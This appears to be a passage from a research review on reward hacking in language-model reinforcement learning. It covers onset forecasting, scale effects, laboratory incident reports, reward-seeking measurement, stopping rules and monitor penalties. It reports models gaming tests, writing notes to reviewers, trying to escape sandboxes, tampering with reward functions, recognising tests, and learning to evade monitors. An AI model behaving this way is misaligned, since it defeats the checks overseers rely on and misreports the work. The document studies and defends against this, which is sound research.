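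A = 0.43 × 0.3 = 0.13,

b = 0.43 × 1 = 0.43, and

new offset = 1.13 × 1 + 0.43 = 1.56.

To turn this back into probabilities, the simulator multiplies the exploit's original odds by e^1.56:

| Outcome on problem 2 | Odds relative to failure | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | (1/95) × e^1.56 = 0.050 | 4.6% |
| Correct program | 4/95 = 0.042 | 3.9% |
| Other failure | 1 | 91.6% |

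The exploit has overtaken the genuine solution on a problem that the model did not attempt in this step. Real updates are much smaller. The simulator averages the signal over all the problems in the step, scales the change by the learning rate and smooths it with the changes from recent steps. Correct programs influence other problems in the same way, and can also affect how common exploits become.

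With 992 problems and two behaviours on each, each part of the update has nearly four million possible influences. Deng and colleagues give every behaviour on every problem two short lists of numbers, one for the influence it sends and one for the influence it receives. They calculate each influence from the sender's first list and the receiver's second list, rather than estimating it separately. They choose the numbers that best reproduce the labels recorded at each step of some real training runs.

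Unlike the selection model, the simulator can represent an exploit spreading from one problem to the next, so it produces different onsets for runs that differ only in problem order. It also produces a range of onsets for a single set-up, because it draws outcomes at random and a rare exploit turns up early in only some of the simulated runs.

### Forecasts for the 4B model

For their main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same random order of problems. They used none of the 4B training runs in the fit. They measured the 4B model's starting frequencies and simulated 100 runs for each of eight 4B set-ups, then compared each set-up's simulated median onset with the median of five real runs. As a benchmark, they also forecast that median from the other five real runs of the same set-up.

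| 4B set-up | Simulator's error | Error when forecasting from five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| First random order | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Second random order | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Exploit-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Exploit-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
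| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

A simulator fitted to a smaller model can forecast onset better than five real runs of the larger model. Onset varies so much that five runs give a noisy estimate of the median, whereas the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs. The last row makes both methods look more accurate because it required only a forecast that gaming would not take over in time. Without it, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

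An error as low as 12.9% is probably partly luck. Given the spread between runs, even a perfect forecast of a set-up's long-run median would typically miss the median of five runs by about 19%, assuming onsets are normally distributed.

The simulator also ranked the set-ups from earliest to latest onset better than five real runs did. Its rank correlation was 0.85, against 0.67 for the real runs, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The set-up with the low learning rate inflates both correlations. If it came last in both the forecast and the real runs, leaving it out would reduce them to about 0.78 and 0.50.

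A cautious developer may care more about unlucky runs than about the median one. Deng and colleagues also tested forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have begun gaming, using a score that penalises late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones. The simulator had almost no advantage on this test, with an average penalty of 0.079 against 0.083 for five real runs. It did better in four of the seven set-ups where gaming took over and worse in three.

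The ten 0.6B runs used for the forecasts took about 133 processor-hours in total, while a single 4B run took about 49. Training five 4B runs for each of the eight set-ups would take nearly 2,000. But the 133 hours don't include measuring the 4B model's starting frequencies, which requires about a million responses (1,024 for each of 992 problems), roughly as many as the 4B model generates in 20 training runs. Generating responses takes less compute than training on them, and a developer needs to measure these frequencies only once per model, so forecasting saves more compute when there are more set-ups to compare.

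### What carries over from 0.6B to 4B

In the simulator, the two models differ only in their starting frequencies. The effects of training on those frequencies, including how strongly an exploit on one problem encourages exploits on others, all come from the 0.6B runs. If the simulator's forecasts are accurate for the 4B model, which is about seven times larger, the two models probably respond to training in similar ways. Size would then affect onset mainly by changing how often a model produces exploits and genuine solutions at the start, and on which problems.

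That would support the selection model's explanation of why comparisons by size disagree, which is that the outcome depends on whether scale raises the frequency of the exploit more than that of the genuine solution.

The accuracy figures alone don't establish this. If the two models start gaming at similar steps under the same set-up, a developer could forecast the larger model's onset by copying the smaller one's. Comparing the simulator with that simple forecast would show how much the starting frequencies and the learned influences contribute to its accuracy. The rank correlation is even weaker evidence about size, since it compares different set-ups of the 4B model with one another.

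Deng and colleagues also kept nearly everything else the same. The simulator learned its influences for particular problems and a particular loophole, and both models come from the same family. If GPT-OSS models transfer exploits between problems more readily, as EleutherAI suspects, influences fitted to a small Qwen model could forecast a later onset than actually occurs in a GPT-OSS model of any size.

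Forecasting is harder for much larger models because the simulator can only model behaviours that have a label and that occur in the runs used to fit it. A simulator fitted to the small networks in the traffic experiments, for example, would have had no data on stopping the cars on the ramp. A much larger language model might likewise find an exploit that neither the 0.6B nor the 4B model produced, and the existing labels might not detect it.

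The training runs were also simple by current standards. The models answered in a single attempt of at most 1,536 tokens, with their step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. A model that reasons at length or takes many actions to complete a task has more ways to find an exploit, and its behaviour may not fit three labels per problem.

The fitted influences predict how behaviours spread but don't explain why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses that question with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a behaviour more common. Such an explanation could be a better basis for extrapolating to larger models than a close fit at two small sizes.

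### Choosing the order of the problems

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to screen different orders of the same training problems. They designed candidate orders by hand, selected the four with the most promising forecasts and trained the 4B model on each. For comparison, they also trained it on a random order and on three orders that followed simple rules: exploit-prone problems first, exploit-prone problems last, and easy problems first. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between forecast and real onset was 0.79.

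The four selected orders delayed real onset by 96.6% on average compared with the other four, so the model could train for almost twice as long before gaming took over. The delay might be smaller compared with a random order alone, because the other four include the easy-first order, which led to early onset.

The simulator can also identify the problems whose exploits most encourage exploits on other problems. When the check used only the printed examples, the most influential problem was to count the ways to colour a grid. One of the model's programs for it returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. A developer could inspect or remove such problems before training, even if the model rarely exploits them at first.

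The selected orders improved the intended skill much less than they delayed gaming. Just before gaming took over, the share of programs that were correct and free of exploits was 4.7% higher in relative terms with these orders (for example, about 21% instead of 20%). Either the model had already learned most of what it could from these problems before the usual onset, or the new orders slowed down the skill along with the exploit. The average gain doesn't show which explanation is right, but the correct-program rates recorded at each step could.

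## Training runs at the large laboratories

The forecasting experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, which wrote short programs in a single attempt. Large laboratories train much bigger models on many kinds of tasks, let them reason at length and use tools, and keep building new training environments (tasks together with their tools and scoring). Their published accounts either follow one model through training or compare finished models. Neither approach varies model size while keeping the training recipe fixed, so neither can show whether a larger model reaches exploit onset sooner. The accounts do show how gaming develops in a large run and what else changes between model generations.

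### Models that already know the exploit

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studies what happens after a model learns to game its coding tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes that study's procedure and repeats it on open models.

MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model information about specific exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents that resembled ordinary training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. Models that learned to use the exploits also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague. The documents alone had not raised the average rate of misbehaviour, which increased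 only after the models learned to use the exploits during reinforcement learning.

The researchers supplied the exploits, so these runs show how long a model takes to start using a trick it has read about. A model of the same size might take far longer if it had to discover the trick itself.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, trained two sizes from each of two model families on hard programming-contest problems, with the same three kinds of loophole that Beigi and colleagues used. In the first set of runs, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In the second, the models had been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, and the prompt did not mention the exploits. A configuration error produced a third set that combined the documents with the prompt describing the exploits.

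| Model | Exploits described in the prompt | Exploits described in documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | learned in most runs | learned | learned |
| Olmo 3 32B | learned in most runs | learned | learned |
| GPT-OSS 20B | learned in most runs | not learned | learned |
| GPT-OSS 120B | learned in most runs | not learned | learned |

The larger model in each family has about five or six times as many parameters as the smaller one, but the two had the same outcome in every setting. The families differed only when the models had to rely on the documents, perhaps partly because the GPT-OSS models had already gone through OpenAI's full training, while the Olmo models in those runs started from earlier checkpoints. These results provide no evidence of a size threshold between 7B and 120B.

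Golechha and colleagues plot exploit rates over training for all four models, but they don't report the step at which exploitation began or define a threshold for its onset. They ran each model twice in the document setting. If onset varies between runs as much as it did in Deng and colleagues' experiments, the average onset steps of two model sizes would have to differ by about 90% to be distinguishable from chance variation.

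The exploit's timing did respond to other changes. Olmo 7B learned to game the tests soonest when the prompt asked it to and latest when the prompt didn't. Olmo 32B learned the exploit faster when the KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving away from its starting point, was weaker. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero after the model had learned the exploit, and the model then learned it again, more robustly, so a single onset date would not fully describe those runs.

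The AISI team found that, before reinforcement learning, training on the documents alone significantly raised the rate of misbehaviour in unrelated evaluations for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, but not for the smaller model of either family. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not find that the documents alone had this effect. Perhaps larger models learn more from the same text. If so, models of different sizes trained on identical documents start reinforcement learning from different points, which makes it harder to compare when gaming begins. The documents barely affected gaming itself at this stage, since the models almost never exploited the tests unless the prompt encouraged it.

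### Three days of lost training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes gaming that nobody had deliberately induced. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, the company noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some training prompts did mention a reviewer, but the model was also writing these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that preceded the behaviour.

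This dates the onset of gaming in a frontier model to within a few days. Anthropic doesn't give an exploit rate or number of steps, or say how far the model's genuine skills had developed by then. There was a usable checkpoint from before the gaming, so in this case at least, the exploit didn't dominate from the start.

A date like this also depends on how closely the company was monitoring training. Anthropic says it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to game rewards until late in training. It relied on a few classifiers at the time, but later built automated checks that cover every environment before and during a run. Better monitoring would make gaming seem to begin earlier in newer models even if the true onset had not changed. Anyone comparing the two Claude models by date of discovery could therefore mistake better detection for an effect of scale.

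The number of flaws to exploit was also growing. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and exploits and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to tasks that didn't work. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

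In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing gaming in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance". That could be because more capable models find more exploits. But the spring backlog arose because the company was building environments too quickly. A laboratory that trains a larger model usually expands its set of environments too, so the larger model is exposed to more flaws whether or not it is better at finding them.

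Anthropic also trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had gamed in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox (the isolated computer system meant to contain it), attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did nothing as severe, and neither did several public Claude models. The model had the same number of parameters before and after the training, so parameter count cannot explain the change in its behavior.

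### Two checkpoints of one o3 run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied checkpoints from a single large reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers looked for changes in how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They had to separate the aim of pleasing the grader from the aim of doing the task, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

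They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on opposite sets of synthetic documents. One set described a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The second copy should break the promise more often if the model follows its developer's wishes, and the first copy should break it more often if the model follows the grader.

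| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Both checkpoints favored the grader, the late one far more strongly. The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke promises before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest, but they did make it honest when they led it to believe that honesty would be rewarded. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, probably because any text about honesty made the model focus more on keeping promises.

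The researchers found a similar trend with morally neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader over users, developers or a fictional European law tended to grow during the run. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, its preference between them changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late checkpoint was simply more easily swayed by documents. The method had also correctly identified which authority GPT-OSS 120B models were trained to please, in a test on short Python tasks.

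These results measure a disposition that would lead a model to game a reward if it believed the reward was flawed, not how often it exploits one. On a separate set of evaluations designed to reveal such behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints were almost alike. They reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42%. The rate of visible gaming could therefore stay nearly flat while the model's dependence on the grader rises.

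The disposition and the gaming seem related. Højmark and colleagues applied their test to a version of GPT-OSS 120B that had learned to cheat on tests in other training. Instilling opposite beliefs about the grader moved its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activations differ between more and less exploitable environments, and that this difference grew during training. The 14B coding model likewise developed internal signs of its exploit before using it often.

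More reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such change. The two models differ in too many ways for this to show which one is typical. The o3 result does show that a model can change a great deal over one run while its size stays fixed. So if a company's next model is larger and also trains for longer, either difference could cause a rise in gaming.

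### Which training pressures spread a trait

Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures, could help to separate such causes. Apollo Research proposed it with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A trait here is a property of a model's behaviour, such as reasoning about the grader.

The selection model from the hidden-word experiments allows a simple version of this accounting. It is an illustration and not Apollo Research's own formula. Let p be the share of rollouts that show the trait, and let r₁ and r₀ be the average rewards of rollouts with and without it. The overall average is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀, so rollouts with the trait beat it by (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀). Putting this into the replicator equation gives

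dp/dt = η p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

If a model has the same tendency in all its environments, the total change is the average of this expression over them, and each environment's contribution can be read off separately. Suppose that a model reasons about its grader in 10% of rollouts. In environments with weak tests this leads it to exploits, and elsewhere it wastes a little effort. The rewards are invented:

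| Environment | Reward with the trait | Reward without it | p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.0360 |
| Complete tests | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.0045 |

The gain in a weak environment is eight times the loss in a sound one. The model therefore acquires the habit once weak environments make up more than one ninth of the total (about 11%), even if most environments penalise it.

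If a larger model solved more problems honestly, its reward without the trait might be 0.80 in both kinds of environment. With the trait, its reward would be 0.90 where tests are weak and 0.75 elsewhere. The gain from exploiting weak tests shrinks to 0.10 while the loss elsewhere stays at 0.05, so the trait now raises average reward only if more than a third of the environments have weak tests. Greater skill therefore makes training less likely to favor the trait, as in the earlier example of an honest solution that competes with an exploit. This effect would be smaller if greater size also made the exploits more reliable.

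The difference r₁ − r₀ measures only an association, so a trait can spread without earning any reward itself if it tends to accompany something that does. For example, long, careful reasoning might solve more problems and also mention the grader more often. Mentions of the grader would then increase even with perfect tests, and fixing the rewards would do little to reduce them.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes reasoning about reward more likely to prevail over behaviours that earn reward without it. In the model, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more diversity it needs to prevail. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

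A short calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a different trick works in each of D kinds of environment, while reasoning about reward works in all of them. Each trick can then earn reward in only 1/D of the rollouts. If a behaviour becomes dominant after a certain number of rewarded samples, as exploits roughly did for Lyu and colleagues, reasoning about reward becomes dominant first when its starting frequency exceeds a trick's starting frequency divided by D. If tricks start at 1% and reasoning about reward at 0.01%, this requires more than 100 kinds of environment. If the reasoning is ten times rarer, it requires more than 1,000.

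Model size enters this calculation only through the starting frequencies. A large laboratory could see more general forms of gaming than an academic group simply because it trains on a wider range of tasks.

### Do newer models game more or less?

Comparisons of finished models give conflicting answers. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model must complete a set of written tasks, but one task file is empty and the scoring program checks little more than the format of each answer. The model games this setting if it invents an answer without reporting that the file is empty. In another, the model writes programs for a set of tests, one of which is wrong, and games the setting if it satisfies that test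 too.

The study compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first with further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model had a higher exploit rate in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. A model that gamed 10% of tasks before this training would game 13% to 27% after it. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because developers use so much coding in this kind of training.

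Since each pair shares its underlying model, the increase comes from training and not from a larger network. Capability still plays some part, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some earlier models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to game them. The smallest increase was in an Olmo pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The researchers measured exploit rates only before and after training, and leave open whether the rates rise smoothly during training or jump at certain points.

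Longer reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both settings gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Two Claude models gamed at least as much without reasoning as with it.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results that seem to point the other way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's Frontier Hazard Tracker ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a gaming rate of 0.8%, and the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cawley's coverage of the results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), raised the possibility that reward hacking was coming to an end.

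The other results make that look premature. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8% of the scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rates vary far more clearly with the developer than with model size. The lowest figures are also imprecise. If each model made about 125 attempts, 0.8% is a single case and 4.1% is about five, a difference that chance could explain.

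Gray Swan's definition is also broad. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is harmful, but it differs from learning to exploit a flawed reward during training.

Tests by other groups are less encouraging. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run in the same set-up. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 frontier models on tasks that involve using tools and found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. The tests differ too much to infer a trend by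 comparing their results.

Even a consistent fall in the gaming rate across generations would not show that larger models are less prone to gaming. To game a task, a model has to find an exploit and then use it. An older model might find an exploit in 40% of tasks and use half of those it finds, gaming 20% of the tasks. A newer model might find one in 80% of tasks but use only 5% of those, so its gaming rate would fall to 4% even though it finds exploits twice as often. EleutherAI's fine-tuned models showed the same separation between finding exploits and using them unasked.

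Developers work on that second factor directly. Anthropic says that repairing its training environments is a major reason its production models are unlikely to engage in the more dangerous kinds of reward-seeking. It also found that alignment training can substantially reduce gaming. These efforts have intensified as models have grown, so their effects are hard to separate from those of size. Differences in pretraining data add to the difficulty.

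Some models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues show selected transcripts of this. In one, GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and submits the code the user would prefer. If more capable models recognise tests more often, their measured rates of specification gaming could fall even if their behaviour outside tests does not improve.

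## When to stop training and how to change the reward

A developer can respond to specification gaming by stopping training before the model comes to rely on the exploit, or by changing the reward. Stopping works only if the model learns the skill well before the exploit and some measurement shows when it starts shifting from the skill to the exploit.

Three hypothetical training runs show why it matters whether the exploit or the intended skill appears first. Every rollout is a correct solution, an exploit or a failure. The verifier accepts both correct solutions and exploits, so the proxy reward is their combined share of rollouts.

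| Step | Skill first: correct, exploit | Both together: correct, exploit | Exploit first: correct, exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, 0% | 10%, 1% | 10%, 5% |
| 50 | 35%, 0% | 20%, 15% | 8%, 45% |
| 100 | 55%, 3% | 28%, 40% | 4%, 85% |
| 150 | 45%, 35% | 20%, 70% | 2%, 95% |
| 200 | 15%, 80% | 10%, 88% | 1%, 98% |

In the skill-first run, a developer who stops at step 100 keeps a model that solves 55% of problems and rarely cheats. When both behaviours grow together, every stopping point trades skill against cheating. Step 100 has the most correct solutions, but exploits already outnumber them, and going back to step 50 lowers the share of problems solved by 8 points. In the exploit-first run, the best checkpoint is the untrained model, so stopping early keeps no gains from training.

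The proxy reward rises throughout all three runs. At step 50 it is 35% in both the first and second runs, although gaming is well under way in the second.

In real runs, the 14B coding model followed the first pattern, and the 3B model exposed to many examples of cheating at Countdown followed the third.

The turn is easy to see when researchers record a clean reward alongside the proxy, as Wang and colleagues did. But a developer who could measure the clean reward on every rollout would train on it. Most can at best check a sample occasionally or use a substitute such as the self-internalisation gap. A warning of the exploit may also come too late to identify the peak, as the probe score did in the 14B run.

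If a warning comes late, the developer can return to a saved checkpoint and lose only the training done since. The checkpoints have to be close together because behavior can change quickly. One of Prime Intellect's hidden words went from appearing in almost no responses to appearing in half of them in about 20 steps.

A stopping step fixed in advance is riskier. Suppose gaming starts at step 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 40 steps, roughly the spread estimated earlier for the 4B forecasting runs. If the starting steps are normally distributed, gaming will have started by step 50 in about one run in six.

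### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why the true reward rises and then falls, and to derive a rule for when to stop training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore corresponds to the direction in this space in which the reward increases fastest.

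The points that some policy can reach form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Training starts inside this solid and moves the policy in the proxy's direction. Both rewards rise as long as the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go further that way, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy most. If that new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward falls. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

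The stopping rule follows from a little trigonometry. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy reward rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. Suppose that the designer knows only that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. In the worst case, the path makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward, which falls once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. This happens exactly when

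cos φ < sin θ.

The developer should therefore stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum.

In the following invented example, the true reward is known to lie within 20 degrees of the proxy, and sin 20° is 0.34. The path has three stretches. In the last two columns, the true reward is exactly 20 degrees from the proxy, on one side in the first and on the other side in the second.

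| Stretch | Angle to proxy | Proxy gain per unit of distance | True gain, unfavourable side | True gain, favourable side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 50° | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 75° | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

The rule ends training before the third stretch because 0.26 is below 0.34. Stopping there avoids a small loss if the true reward is on the unfavourable side, but gives up a substantial gain if it is on the favourable side. The designer doesn't know which case applies, so making sure to avoid the loss means giving up some reward that training could have earned.

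Karwowski and colleagues prove that, with a correct bound on the angle, the true reward never falls before the stopping point. If the proxy's gains per unit of distance shrink steadily, the stopping rule also picks the point on the path with the best worst-case true reward. They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as mazes of up to 14 by 14 cells and random environments of up to 512 states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the rule prevented every such fall. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was known to be close to the true reward. Since about four fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent, the rule makes sense mainly where a fall would do serious harm.

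If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee disappears and the result can be as bad as with unrestricted training. Estimating the angle requires either some access to the true reward, such as expert ratings, or knowledge of how accurate a learned reward is. The method also requires the frequencies of all state-action pairs, and estimating these in a large environment takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

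The geometry doesn't fully describe language models either. It predicts that the true reward rises at first whenever the angle is below 90 degrees, because it assumes training moves almost directly towards higher proxy reward, which a network with shared parameters can't always do. In the small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell from the first update when half of the accepted answers were exploits.

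### Signals from inside the reward model

Another way to decide when to stop training is to look for answers that the reward model represents in an unusual way. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model called InfoRM to compress each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping information that helps predict human preferences and discarding the rest. The researchers then compare these numbers for the policy's answers and for answers from the model before reinforcement learning. Answers that game the reward appear as outliers, far from the cluster formed by the earlier model's answers.

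Miao and colleagues measure the distance in units of the cluster's own spread. For example, suppose each list has two independent numbers, and a new answer is 3 standard deviations from the average on one and 1 on the other. Its squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. If the original answers follow a normal distribution, only about 0.7% of them would be that far out. They flag an answer when this percentage is below a threshold such as 1%, and call the share of flagged answers the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. With a 1% threshold, a developer would expect about 1% of answers to be flagged at the start of training and could stop training when the share climbs.

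The measure can be used without a list of known exploits or a second judge. Miao and colleagues found the outlier pattern across four language models and 15 datasets. They propose using the measure to decide when to stop training early and to tune training settings. They also use the distance as a penalty during training. This discourages outliers without tying the policy to its original wording, which a KL penalty would do.

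However, if reinforcement learning teaches a better way of answering, the resulting answers could also lie outside the original cluster, and a strict threshold would stop training too soon. An exploit that resembles ordinary answers in the compressed list would go undetected.

### Estimating exploits that have hardly appeared

EleutherAI's early estimates of exploit rates in GPT-OSS 20B depend on opening words that lead the model towards an exploit. To get natural openings, the group fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploitative solutions that contained no reasoning, then let the copy reason and took the first words it wrote.

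The group checked these estimates against exploit rates measured by ordinary sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Developers would most want the estimate for showing that an exploit is unlikely to occur even once in a training run, but this is where its errors are worst. At the first checkpoint's rates, the estimate implies 0.0003 exploits in a run of 100,000 rollouts, while the measured rate implies 29. The estimate also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate rose. Later it became too high and even exceeded 100%, which is possible because it is a weighted average in which a few samples can carry very large weights.

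The estimate was more accurate for four complicated types of exploit that first appeared around checkpoint 25. At that point, the estimate for them was 0.081%, and the measured value was 0.099%. But estimates for all types had started to improve by then, so the close match may not be specific to rare exploits.

The trend was more useful than the level, but how well it worked in EleutherAI's easy test depended on which model wrote the opening words. EleutherAI scored its predictions by the chance that they ranked an exploit type that later became common above one that didn't. Using the first few checkpoints, the score was 1.00 when the model's own copy wrote the opening words, 0.82 when a fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B wrote them, and 0.52, about the same as guessing, when Claude wrote them on request. An early indicator built on one model may therefore be much less useful on another.

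### A small change in the weights

Even a small change to the reward can matter where stopping early can't help. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3 4B to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combined the number of factual claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supported, and the quality of the writing. In one version all three counted equally, and in the other the number of claims counted double.

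| Score, from 0 to 1 | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with double weight on detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

With equal weights the model became more accurate. With double weight on detail it filled its biographies with invented dates, places and awards.

Equal weights did not remove the incentive to invent facts. The three scores add up to 1.40 for the accurate model and 1.46 for the inventive one, so the equal-weight reward also scores invention slightly higher. (A small penalty for overly simple writing can only lower the accurate model's total.) The model apparently didn't find this strategy in 200 steps, but it might in a longer run, as might a model that invents more plausible details from the start. A safe pilot run can therefore mean either that the reward is sound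 or that the pilot model missed the exploit. Comparing the scores of known exploits with those of honest answers helps to tell these cases apart.

### Penalising what a monitor catches

A developer who can't repair the reward can add a monitor that looks for gaming. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this on the coding task in which the model can overwrite its tests. They used two kinds of monitor, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a language-model judge that reads the answer. They either deducted 3 points from a flagged rollout, the amount that passing the tests earns, or left it out of the update, which they call screening. They trained with each set-up ten times for 400 steps and counted a run as gaming if exploits outnumbered correct programs or if correct programs almost disappeared.

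| Intervention | Runs that gamed the reward | Correct programs after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | – |
| Penalty from a probe trained on other tasks | most | slightly fewer than before training |
| Penalty from a Qwen3 235B judge | most | 12.7%, slightly more than before training |
| Penalty from a GLM 5.1 judge | fewer than with Qwen3 235B | 19.4% |
| Screening with perfect labels | 4 of 10 | – |
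| No monitor, easier problems | 6 of 10 | about 4 points more than with hard problems |

Before training, the Qwen and GLM judges were about equally accurate on a fixed set of programs, at 86% and 85%. They differed only when a policy was learning against them. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes, at 70% or 90% accuracy, matched or outperformed the real ones, because random mistakes have no pattern for a policy to exploit.

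A monitor has to be accurate enough that honest attempts earn more on average than exploits. An exploit earns 3.5 points, but a monitor that catches 90% of exploits cuts their average reward to 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 1.55 on average, or 1.25 if the monitor wrongly penalises one attempt in ten, so honest attempts earn more in either case. In general, with a monitor of accuracy a, honest attempts earn more when their success rate exceeds 2(1 − a), which is 20% for a monitor with 90% accuracy and 60% for one with 70%. The untrained model solved about 20% of the hard problems, so even the monitor with 90% accuracy gave honest programming no clear advantage at the start.

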